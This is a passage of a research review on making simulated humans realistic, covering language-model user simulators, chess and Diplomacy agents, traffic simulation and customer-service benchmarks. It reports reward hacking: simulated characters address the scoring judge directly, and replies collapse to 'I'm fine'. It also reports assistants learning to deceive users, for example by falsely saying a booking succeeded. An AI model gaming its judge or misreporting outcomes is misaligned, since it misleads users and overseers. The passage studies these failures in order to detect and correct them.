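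The assistant version trained on rewards alone did slightly better than the final model, so these scores don't support the decision to start from a base model. The difference is small relative to chance variation, which can move the average by about a point because most tasks have only about 100 examples. On a separate test of simulated customers, the version that started from the base model scored higher, at 75.4 against 71.4.

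At least nine of the 23 tasks also use a language model judge set up in the same way as the one that gave the rewards. High scores on those tasks show that the model learned to produce responses that this judge rates highly, which may not be the same as behaving like a person. The strongest assistants did best on some tasks about human error. On a multiple-choice test of which mistakes pupils make in mathematics, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74, the final OdysSim model 59 and the model trained only by imitation 18.

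### How the simulators gamed their rewards

The team checked for *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. They tracked reply length and how often a model tried to influence its judge, and found three cases.

In Sotopia, the judge reads the finished dialogue and rates it. Some simulated characters began to address the judge directly, for example by saying that the relationship score should be perfect, instead of getting on better with the other character. Gao and colleagues had considered the models of 2022 too weak for such adversarial behaviour, but a model with only 8 billion parameters learned it during ordinary training.

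The team added another language model to detect remarks aimed at the judge, and penalised the replies it caught. The detected rate fell from between 20% and 25% to nearly zero. However, since the detector was now part of the reward, the model could in principle have learned to phrase such remarks in ways it missed. Only a separate check, such as people reading a sample of the dialogues, could rule this out.

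Reward hacking probably does not explain most of the final model's good result in Sotopia. The model scored 49.2 on the hard scenarios, compared with 31.9 for GPT-5.5, but it had already reached 45.6 after the imitation stage, when there was no reward to exploit.

The second case came from Humanual, a group of tasks in which the model writes what a particular person would write in a chat, an email or a book review. The judge compared the reply with the person's real one and subtracted points for each mistake. In response, the model shortened its replies to phrases like "I'm okay" and "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing a judge could mark as wrong.

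This reward favours silence. Suppose each claim in a reply has a 30% chance of counting as a mistake, and each mistake loses one point. A reply with five claims then loses 1.5 points on average, one with a single claim loses 0.3, and one with no claims loses nothing. Becoming more accurate reduces the loss per claim, but saying less is easier and always reduces the average loss. The reward also penalises faithful variation, because a person who answered the same message on another day would say some things differently and lose points for them.

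If the judge instead gave a point for each correct claim and took one away for each mistake, the reply with five claims would earn 2 points on average and the empty one would earn nothing. The team moved in this direction by replacing the count of mistakes with a rubric, a list of qualities that the judge scores. They also rewarded replies for being about as long as the person's real reply and for sharing words with it. The collapse stopped, and reply lengths became much more realistic.

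In the third case, Coser, the model plays characters from novels. Here too the judge subtracted points for mistakes, and the length of the replies became badly distorted. The rubric largely corrected this as well. The detector contributed to neither correction, because a short, bland reply such as "I'm fine" is not suspicious in itself, and many real people answer that way. The problem was that nearly all the replies had become like that, which can be seen only by comparing the lengths of many replies with those of real ones.

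The gains on the repaired tasks varied widely. The final model scored 28.2 on Humanual's chat task, compared with 24.7 for the untrained Qwen3 assistant, and 62.6 on Coser, compared with 43.5. The repaired rewards are still proxies. Rewarding word overlap with the recorded reply favours the most predictable wording, and reply length can no longer serve as an independent warning sign once it is part of the reward. A developer who uses such rewards needs to keep some statistics out of them, such as how often simulated people ask questions, disagree or change the subject, and compare these with human records throughout training.

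## Building agents that are both strong and human-like

Realism is easier to study in games and driving than in conversation. A chess program wins or loses, a car reaches its destination or hits something, and there are millions of records of what people did in the same situations. Researchers can therefore measure performance and behavioural fidelity on the same agent and see how much a gain in one reduces the other.

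### Chess programs that predict human moves

Chess programs have been stronger than any person since about 2005. To give ordinary players a chance, developers usually limit how many moves ahead the program searches. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this makes a program play like a weaker person. The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating was about 1525. The researchers sorted them into nine groups by the players' rating, from 1100 to 1900, and measured how often a program chose the move the person had played. They left out each player's first five moves, which people have often memorised, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

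Stockfish, the leading program at the time, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Of the versions tested, the one that looked furthest ahead best predicted players of almost every rating, including people it would easily beat. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead made it lose more often but did not make it choose weak players' moves. Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself, matched up to 46% of human moves, but each version did about equally well on weak and strong players.

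McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learned from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating group. Maia plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to make, without looking ahead. The table shows the percentage of human moves that each program matched. The last two rows come from later tests by Jacob and colleagues on similar games.

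| Program | Players rated 1100 | 1500 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 15 half-moves ahead | about 36 | – | 41 |
| Leela, a mid-strength version | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Maia trained on that rating | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| The same Maia with search, best setting | 51.3 | 52.9 | 54.3 |

Each Maia version was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did, although all the programs predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. The differences between ratings were fairly small, since the 1100 and 1900 versions chose the same move in 65% of positions.

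The percentage of matched moves is the accuracy measure described earlier, which favours an agent that always gives the most popular answer. In chess, such an agent can play better than the people it imitates. Suppose ten players face the same ten positions, and each blunders in a different one but otherwise plays the same sound move as the others. An agent that always plays the most common move matches 90% of their moves and never blunders. Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia versions seem to outplay the people they imitate when they always play their most likely move.

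Maia's successors predict human moves more accurately. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions of Maia with one model trained on 169 million games. The model takes both players' ratings as input, in 11 categories, so a developer can change the level of play without changing the model (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on the same 884,049 positions. The original Maia matched 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 52.0%, a 2024 model called Allie 55.7%, and Maia-3 57.1%. Some of the improvement comes from showing the model the preceding positions, which can reveal a player's plan.

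Monroe and colleagues used the same network design in Leela and made it more than 100 Elo points stronger. On Elo, the usual rating scale for chess, a 100-point advantage means scoring about 64% against the weaker side. They conclude that playing strength and compatibility with people need not conflict. Their results support this for the network design, but they trained separate models for the two goals. The model that helped Leela win tournaments learned from a program's games against itself, while Maia-3 learned from people's games.

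### Why looking ahead can add realism

Maia imitates strong players less well than weak ones. The 1900 version plays below the level of the average player it learned from, except in very fast games, where people have little time to think. Jacob and colleagues suspected that Maia lacked planning, and added a search that stays close to its predictions.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

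$$Q(a)+c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n(a)+1},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result the search has found for that move so far, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that Maia gives it, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries. Moves that people often play get more attention, but a move that keeps turning out badly loses it. After 50 tries, the agent chooses each move with a probability equal to its share of the tries. The constant $c$ does the job of $\lambda$ in the KL formula, so a larger $c$ keeps the agent closer to Maia.

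With a suitable $c$, the search made every model tested more accurate at predicting human moves. A model of professional Go players also improved, from 57.8% to 58.5%. The gains in accuracy were small, but the models became much stronger. With some settings, a model using search won more than 90% of games against the same model without it and still predicted people better. After an adjustment to the search's output, the probabilities it gave to all the moves, not only the most likely one, also fitted human play better.

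A made-up position shows how this can happen. Suppose Maia gives a natural-looking capture a probability of 60% and a quiet retreat 40%, and the search finds that the capture wins 30% of the time and the retreat 50%. The KL formula raises the retreat's probability to 64% with $\lambda=0.2$ and to 97% with $\lambda=0.05$. If 65% of players at this level notice the problem with the capture and retreat, giving the search a little weight brings the agent almost exactly to the human rate, and giving it more makes the agent retreat far more often than people do.

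The results fit this explanation. Search raised accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated 1100 and by 1.1 points for those rated 1900, who presumably plan more. The best value of $c$ was also lower for the stronger players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, but Jacob and colleagues attribute the conflicting result to the search settings. In their own tests, a low $c$ also made predictions less accurate than using no search.

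People also spend more time on some moves than on others. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which learned from 91 million games to predict a person's move, thinking time and decision to resign. Allie searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. In 7,483 online games, 2,412 people played against several versions of Allie and the original Maia. The version of Allie with this search differed from its opponents' strength by 49 Elo points on average. A player who is 49 points stronger scores about 57%, so the games were close to even. However, the search raised move-prediction accuracy only slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%.

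*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tests whether search improves predictions of the very best players' moves. A chess engine rates the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, and a small model learns from human games how much those ratings should change Maia-3's probabilities. For fast games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Log loss fell by 22% for players above 3000, 4% for those between 2800 and 2900, and less than 1% for those between 2500 and 2800.

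Calculation may also matter below 2800, but the model usually had no search results to use there, because Carlson had engine ratings only for the slower games, which made up about 6% of the data. Above 3000, computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules produced at least three-quarters of the original data. Carlson removed them, which left 105 players, but any undetected cheats would make an engine look better at predicting people.

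### Diplomacy and shared conventions

An agent can beat people at chess while ignoring how they play. This is harder in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, move simultaneously, and usually need allies to make progress. An agent that misjudges what the others will do can make moves that would be excellent among copies of itself but fail among people.

A simpler game shows why *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself, can lead to this. Two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each earns 1 if both keep to the same side and nothing otherwise. Agents that start by choosing at random will eventually all keep to one side, but it could be either one. If they settle on the left, they score perfectly with each other but crash into people who keep right.

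Now suppose 99% of people keep right, and a KL penalty ties the agents to the human policy. While the other agents still choose at random, both sides give the same average reward, so only the penalty favours one side, and the best policy is to keep right 99% of the time. Once most agents keep right, doing so also earns more reward. The human data are needed only to select between the two conventions. A weak penalty may not be enough if the convention people don't use gives a higher reward.

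Jacob and colleagues tested their method, piKL, in *no-press* Diplomacy, where players cannot send messages. piKL searches up to 30 likely moves per player for a stable set of choices, penalising each player for departing from the human policy. With a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.1$, the agent predicted human moves about as well as imitation did but scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. At $\lambda=0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted moves about 6% better. Two agents trained by self-play predicted human moves poorly, with accuracies of 29.1% and 37.8%.

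Each game then had seven players drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, some humanlike and some not, with no human players. An average player would score 14.3%. The piKL agent scored 32.9%, a similar search without the penalty 31.3%, and plain imitation 7.9%. Search clearly helped, but the difference between the top two is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

Later agents played against people. In 2022, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues introduced Diplodocus, which applies the human penalty during self-play training as well as during search. Two versions played no-press Diplomacy in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they came first and third in an Elo ranking. Meta's Cicero, from the same year, played the full game, negotiating in written messages. In 40 games in an online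 league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. These results support the idea that an agent gains from staying compatible with human play, but they do not measure how closely the agents' choices matched people's.

### Scoring realistic traffic

Driving also depends on conventions. The most widely used measure of realism for simulated traffic comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, run by the self-driving car company Waymo. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a simulator gets a map and about one second of recorded traffic with up to 128 road users, and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds.

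The score depends on how likely the real recording was, judging by those 32 versions. The simulator loses points if the real car braked and none of the simulated ones did, or if its cars behave so variably that the real behaviour looks improbable. The score therefore favours simulators that sample from a range of plausible behaviour, because 32 copies of a single best guess would do badly whenever people might reasonably have done something else.

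*UniMM* (2025) lists the measures, which fall into three groups. The motion measures cover speed and acceleration, both along the path and in turning. The interaction measures cover the distance to the nearest object, collisions and the time to collision. The road measures cover the distance to the edge of the road and whether a vehicle leaves it. The total is a weighted average, and the scores that *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives for two simulators imply weights of 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for the road.

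In one of those two simulators, every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. It scores 0.40, so a score must be well above that to be meaningful. The other, a learned simulator called TrafficBots V1.5, scores 0.699. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* introduces a model whose driving style a developer can adjust, and it scores 0.715. The top-ranked simulators mostly imitate recorded traffic and don't offer this control.

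### Half an hour of human driving

In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained simulated drivers through self-play while keeping them close to recorded human driving. These drivers drove more like people and coordinated better with recorded traffic. The simulator was slow, so 140 million training steps on 200 traffic scenes took five days. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used the same idea to train for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on a single graphics processor.

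One method first trains a small model to imitate a chosen amount of recorded driving. It then trains new agents to drive among copies of themselves. Each agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, a penalty of 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and a KL penalty for departing from the imitation model. The method uses the direction of the KL divergence that heavily penalises an agent for dropping actions people take.

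In the main test, one simulated car drove through 10,000 new scenes in which everyone else repeated their recorded movements. The table includes a version of SMART, a leading imitation model, that was trained on the full Waymo dataset and then adjusted to stay close to human driving when it runs on its own output. An at-fault collision is one that the tested car caused.

| Agent | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Reached goal safely | Realism score |
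|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 96.7% | 0.680 |
| Self-play tied to human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 96.8% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 65.4% | 0.755 |

Thirty minutes of human driving data made the self-play agent safer and more realistic without reducing how often it reached its goal. More data hardly changed these results. With only ten minutes, the agent reached its goal safely 94.1% of the time, less often than with no human data. This is probably because an imitation model fitted to so little driving is a poor guide.

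The self-play agent without human data drove too fast. Its training reward was worth more the sooner it arrived, so it finished in 3.8 seconds on average, while the agent tied to human data took 6.4. It also squeezed through narrow gaps, and 23% of the collisions it caused had impact speeds above 15 miles an hour, compared with 2% for the agent tied to human data. People want to arrive on time but seldom try to arrive as early as physically possible, so the reward left out something that drivers care about.

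SMART scored highest on realism but caused more than twice as many collisions as the agent tied to human data. That it seldom reached the goal is less surprising, because it learned to continue recorded traffic rather than to reach a particular place. The gap in collisions was larger when the same model controlled every vehicle, as in a traffic simulation, with SMART's vehicles colliding in 6.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the agent tied to 30 minutes of human data.

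None of these tests involved live drivers. A recorded car does not brake when the tested car pulls out, so some collisions are unavoidable and others may be too easy to avoid. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against the recordings had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2% to 0.3% when tested with recorded cars, but 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves, which suggests they had adapted to traffic that never reacts. The agents tied to human data also did worse in the 200 hardest scenes, causing collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

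### Training on the realism score

Because a computer can calculate the Waymo score, developers have begun to train models on it. *RLFTSim* (2026) started from the small version of SMART and used reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. After one pass through the data, the model improved on all three groups of measures and had a higher total score than the adjusted SMART model in the table above.

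This is not independent evidence of more realistic traffic, because the score was also the reward. Reward hacking is probably less likely than with a language model judge, because the score is based on a comparison with real recordings rather than a judgement that an agent could influence. But the score covers only eight seconds, so it misses unrealistic behaviour that shows up over longer periods, such as drivers who never get tired or traffic jams that never form.

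Rare failures also have little effect on an average score. If simulated cars crash in 2% of cases where the real cars did not, the collision measure falls by about 2%. That measure is only part of the interaction group, which makes up 45% of the total, so the total falls by less than 0.01. SMART led the agent tied to human data by 0.03. A simulator can therefore score higher by matching speeds slightly better, even if it crashes far more often than people do. Real drivers hardly ever cause a crash in a nine-second clip, so SMART's crash rate of 1.6% is unrealistic as well as unsafe.

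Higher scores probably mean more realistic traffic when the baseline is as crude as cars that never turn or brake. Among the best simulators, a difference of a few hundredths is too small to decide which one to use. A developer who tests driving software needs to separately compare crash rates and near misses with human records.

### Building movements from human ones

Letting the agent choose only among things that people have done is stricter than a KL penalty. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, using a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball.

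A method called MAQ cuts recordings of human movements into short sequences, usually of nine actions. A network learns to represent these sequences with a limited set of codes, and to turn a code back into movements that suit the hand's current position. The agent then learns, through reinforcement learning, to choose among these codes instead of controlling each joint directly. It can combine human movements in new ways to earn more reward, but it cannot easily produce movements unlike a human's.

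Guo and colleagues added MAQ to three existing training methods, using about two dozen human recordings per task. The similarity score in the table compares the agent's sequence of hand and object positions with human recordings. It is 1 for an agent as close to people as they are to one another and 0 for an agent that moves at random. For the last column, 19 people watched pairs of videos, one of a person's recorded movements and one of an agent's, and picked the one they thought was human. An agent that nobody could tell from a person would be picked 50% of the time.

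| Training method | Task success, without → with MAQ | Similarity | Picked as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 19% → 28% | −0.49 → 0.56 | 19% → 34% |
| IQL | 14% → 39% | 0.21 → 0.63 | 13% → 32% |
| RLPD | 68% → 52% | 0.10 → 0.56 | 24% → 39% |
| Imitation only | 11% | 0.16 | 24% |

MAQ made all three methods more humanlike, but its effect on performance depended on how good the original method was. The two weaker methods improved, probably because human movements gave them a useful starting point. The strongest, RLPD, succeeded less often. Most of that loss came from the hammering task, where its success rate fell from 100% to 56%, while on the door task it fell only from 96% to 93%. Guo and colleagues say that MAQ does not significantly reduce success, which seems inconsistent with the hammering result.

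MAQ made RLPD open the door more like a person. Without MAQ, RLPD pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling, which worked but looked wrong to the judges. With MAQ, it gripped the handle, turned it and pulled. In a separate test that also compared agents with one another, people preferred RLPD with MAQ in 71% of its comparisons and the real human recordings in 74% of theirs. RLPD with MAQ scored only 39% in direct comparison with a person, so judging such claims requires knowing what the agent was compared with. With 19 judges and four tasks, each percentage in the table comes from only 76 choices and has a margin of error of about 10 points.

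### When one agent can serve both aims

Optimising for a payoff makes an agent more like people if people are pursuing that payoff too and the imitation model underestimates how well they do it. This is true of strong chess players but less so of weak ones. At $c=2$, search raised accuracy for players rated 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3% but lowered it for those rated 1100 from 51.1% to 50.8%. A developer simulating a mixed population should therefore set the search strength separately for each skill level.

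Staying close to human behaviour improves performance when success depends on what people expect, as in Diplomacy and traffic. It can reduce performance on tasks that an agent does alone, where a method that no person would use may work better. For example, nobody had to anticipate the movements of the robot hand that hammered a nail every time.

Even where performance and human-likeness mostly agree, the best setting for one is seldom the best for the other. In Diplomacy, the agent predicted people as well as imitation did at $\lambda=0.1$, but won more at $\lambda=0.001$. One trained system can offer both settings, but a developer has to choose between them for each use. The practical way to choose is to run the agent at several values of $\lambda$, record its payoff and how well it matches people who were not in the training data, and stop increasing the optimisation when the match starts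 to get worse.

All of this requires human records and a payoff that captures most of what people want. Both are hard to get for the regulator's simulated negotiation. Public records may show what the parties proposed, but seldom what each would have accepted or how much it valued a deal. A search that plans ahead with the wrong values would produce negotiators who competently pursue goals the real ones don't have.

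## Testing and training AI assistants on simulated users

Customer service tests avoid part of this difficulty because whoever writes the test decides what the customer wants. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, one language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop and gets private instructions, such as to return an air purifier. A second model, the assistant, gets the company's policies and tools for looking up and changing orders. After the conversation, a program compares the company's database with the expected result and gives the assistant a score of 1 or 0.

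The score therefore depends on both models. Suppose 20% of real customers give all the details in their first message, but 80% of simulated ones do. For two invented assistants, that changes the ranking:

| Assistant | Success, details given at once | Success, details given bit by bit | Score with simulator | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 66% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 78% | 72% |

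The agreeable simulator inflates both assistants' scores and ranks the worse one higher. A simulator that mixes up its instructions lowers the scores instead. One that is rude and evasive in every conversation makes a good stress test, but an assistant's success rate with it is a poor guide to how the assistant would do with ordinary customers.

### The same tasks with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, always with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customers, and its success rate reached 77.8% with the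 easiest of them.

The transcripts suggest why. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, and people were polite in 15.3%. In the air purifier task, the person typed just a name and postcode when asked for them, was later unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three.

Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: style, how the user gives information, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. For each feature, such as the share of polite turns, the score is

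$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

where $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ the human one. GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48. Because the formula compares averages, it can't detect a simulator whose customers are all equally polite. The other two scores cover the users' ratings of the assistant and the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate the ECE, the researchers group tasks by difficulty and average the absolute differences between simulated and human success rates, giving larger groups more weight.

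The human groups scored 92.7 on the index when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulators that behaved more like people did not always produce more accurate success rates. GPT-4o scored 31.5 on style, yet its ECE was 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 between groups of people. GPT-5.1 came closest to people in its reactions to problems but had an ECE of 17.2 points.

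The assistant failed more often with four models trained specifically to simulate users or play characters than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of complicated instructions. One of the models sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

A prompt based on these findings did not help either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose to twice the human rate, emotional language became rarer, and the ECE grew from 18 to 29 points. Correcting a simulator's visible faults can therefore make it a less accurate test of the assistant.

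Simulated users also rate assistants more favourably than people do. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successes, so the check can't replace human opinion. Some of these people may have been wrong, because a customer can believe a refund has gone through when it hasn't.

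### Whose experience the simulator misses

An average over all users can hide large differences between them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. To choose the 18, the researchers had first run each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as the customer too. They picked three tasks at each success rate from 0 in 5 to 5 in 5, so the simulated average was 50% by design.

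| Group | Success with people | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average was about right for speakers of Standard American English and almost 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between these two groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. With about 40 people in a group, chance alone could produce an ECE of up to about 8 points, so the smaller differences in the last column are hard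 to interpret.

The direction of the error varied with difficulty. On tasks that the assistant never completed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks it completed in three runs out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the first gap comes from grouping tasks by only five runs each. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. If all true success rates were equally common across tasks, a task with no successes in five runs would have an expected rate of 14%, and one with three successes 57%. The grouping could then explain nearly half of the first gap but hardly any of the second.

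Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. A developer who worked only from simulated failures would spend too much time on the assistant's mistakes and too little on helping customers who leave out information.

However, the people in both studies were following a script. A customer who wants two refunds is less likely to forget the second than a paid participant working from a list. Some of the human errors may therefore come from role-playing, and the success rate with real customers could be higher than either study found.

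### Evolving personas

If a hand-written persona prompt fails, a developer can search for better ones automatically. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) starts with a program that writes several personas for each task. The personas all want the same thing from the assistant but communicate differently. For instance, some give only one requested detail at a time. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly edits the program, and the search keeps versions that score well.

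The score has two parts. A classifier uses 19 features, such as message length and politeness, to estimate how likely each conversation is to involve a real person. A *coverage* score measures how far each human conversation is from the nearest simulated one, and how far each simulated conversation is from the nearest human one. Coverage makes it harder to score well by repeating one convincing character or by finding odd behaviour that fools the classifier. For customer service, the human conversations are the ones Zhou and colleagues collected.

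On held-out retail tasks, the classifier gave the default simulator an average 11% probability of being human, the evolved personas 78% and real people 95%. With another model as the simulator, average message length fell from 54.6 words to 11.4, close to the human average of 9.2.

These results use the same measures that guided the search. The classifier was trained only to distinguish people from the default simulator, so it can label anything unlike the default as human. This seems to have happened with a set of general chatbot conversations. It gave the evolved personas a 99% probability of being human, the same as it gave real people, but their average behaviour scored only 49.7 on the four behavioural parts of Zhou and colleagues' index, compared with 81.4 for people. The personas handled uncertainty no more like people than the default simulator did.

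A blinded test provides more independent evidence. Sixteen judges rated evolved personas as human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% and the default simulator 46.5%. This is strong evidence that conversations with the evolved personas read like conversations with people. Neither the judges nor the classifier measured whether an assistant succeeds as often with these personas as with people, which a benchmark needs to get right.

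### Training on the simulator's own replies

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates shoppers who scroll, click and buy instead of chatting. Its data cover 64,729 sessions by 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform. Its method, On-Policy Trajectory Distillation, has the simulator write its own reply to a recorded situation and then corrects every token of that reply. This is meant to reduce the errors that build up when a simulator continues from its own output.

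The corrections come from a teacher, a frozen copy of the model that has already learned from human records. The teacher also sees a summary of what the shopper wanted, which another model wrote after reading the whole session. Since the simulator won't have this summary, the method limits its influence. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $q_0(v)$ without the summary and $q_I(v)$ with it, the target is

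$$q_\lambda(v)\propto q_0(v)^{1-\lambda}\,q_I(v)^{\lambda}.$$

The method uses the largest permitted $\lambda$ that keeps the KL divergence from $q_0$ below a set limit. Suppose there are only two options, and the summary raises the probability of one from 20% to 80%. Then $\lambda=0.5$ gives that option a probability of 50%, with a divergence of 0.22 nats. A second term in the training loss rewards imitation of the recorded reply.

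In training, every reply starts from a situation that a real shopper reached, so the simulator is trained to continue its own sentences but not to recover from its own earlier clicks. It still beat eight other simulators within single sessions on all eight measures of fidelity, which ranged from the next action to how sessions ended. Over several sessions by the same user, it came first on five.

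The training loss included none of those session measures, and Zhao and colleagues added a test even further removed from it. The platform had run an A/B test in which some users saw one ranking of products and others saw another. The researchers repeated the comparison with 10,000 simulated users and divided the simulated change in click rate by the real one.

| Simulator | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
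|---|---|
| Same small model, untrained | 0.004 |
| STA, an earlier shopping simulator | 0.297 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.154 |

An A/B test addresses the worry from the office study that an agent matched to recordings may not respond to a change as people would. A model with 2 billion parameters came closer to the real effect than far larger general models, which overreacted. But this was a single test on the platform that supplied the training data, and it can't show how often the simulator would pick the better of two rankings when the real difference is small.

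### Modelling the user's thinking

Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, argue that prompting an agent to act frustrated changes its wording but provides no mechanism for frustration to change its behaviour. Their simulated desktop user has separate modules for observing the screen, interpreting it, monitoring progress, choosing an action and carrying it out. The modules share a memory, a current understanding of the situation and a list of traits and states. In one demonstration, a report was unavailable at first. With low initial frustration, the agent tried again and got it, but with high initial frustration it gave up after one attempt and asked for help.

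On 1,208 recorded human actions, COGENT predicted the exact action 59.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the same model, GPT-5.4, with a prompt to imitate a user. In 43 live tasks, Chi and colleagues compared sequences of actions by counting the edits needed to turn one into another, as a share of their length. They then calculated a *human-normalised gap* for each task:

$$\mathrm{HNG}=\frac{D_{AH}}{D_{HH}+10^{-6}}.$$

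$D_{AH}$ is the average distance between the agent and people, $D_{HH}$ is the average distance between two people, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. A gap of 1 means the agent differs from people as much as people differ from one another. For a sampler, a gap below 1 is no better than a gap of 1, because an agent that always took the most typical route could also score below 1.

| Agent | Sequence distance | Human-normalised gap |
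|---|---|---|
| COGENT | 0.511 | 2.02 |
| Prompted to imitate a user | 0.612 | 2.15 |
| Same prompt, majority vote of five proposals | 0.532 | 1.89 |
| Ordinary computer-use agent | 0.595 | 2.20 |

COGENT was about twice as far from people as people were from each other, and its gap did not differ significantly from any of the others. The gap gives extra weight to tasks that people do in similar ways. If people differ by 0.1 on one task and the agent differs from them by 0.4, the gap for that task is 4.

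Chi and colleagues based the design on theories of cognition instead of tuning it to these scores, so gaming them is not the main concern. Some of COGENT's gain on sequences may come from extra computation, because the voting agent used roughly as many model calls and nearly matched it. COGENT's mix of action types was still significantly closer to the human mix than the voting agent's was.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. The relationships among the agent's simulated states, such as effort and frustration, ranked in much the same order as those among people's self-reports. But people under more time pressure switched less often between mouse and keyboard, while the agent showed no significant link between time pressure and switching, and its estimate was in the opposite direction. For now, the design is better suited to exploring how a forgetful or frustrated user might act than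 to estimating how many users will act that way.

### What an assistant learns from its simulator

A simulator's errors matter more when a developer trains an assistant against it, because the assistant adapts to them. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare soup together. Agents trained by self-play coordinated well with each other but poorly with people. Agents trained with a partner that imitated human play generally did better with people. The researchers trained agents with one imitation model and tested them with another, fitted to separate recordings, so that an agent could not score well just by learning its training partner's quirks.

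The Overcooked agents had learned to rely on a partner who didn't exist, but an assistant trained on users' approval can also learn to deceive its users. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models with feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate the users into giving good ratings, for example by claiming that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only about 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating the rest normally. Average satisfaction would not reveal the manipulation, because the deceived users are satisfied.

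The models in both studies are old, but the weaknesses that make exploitation possible remain. Simulated users still rate assistants too generously, and OdysSim's characters learned to try to influence the judge that scored them. Training an assistant on GPT-5.1's ratings would probably do little to make it less robotic, because the ratings are already high.

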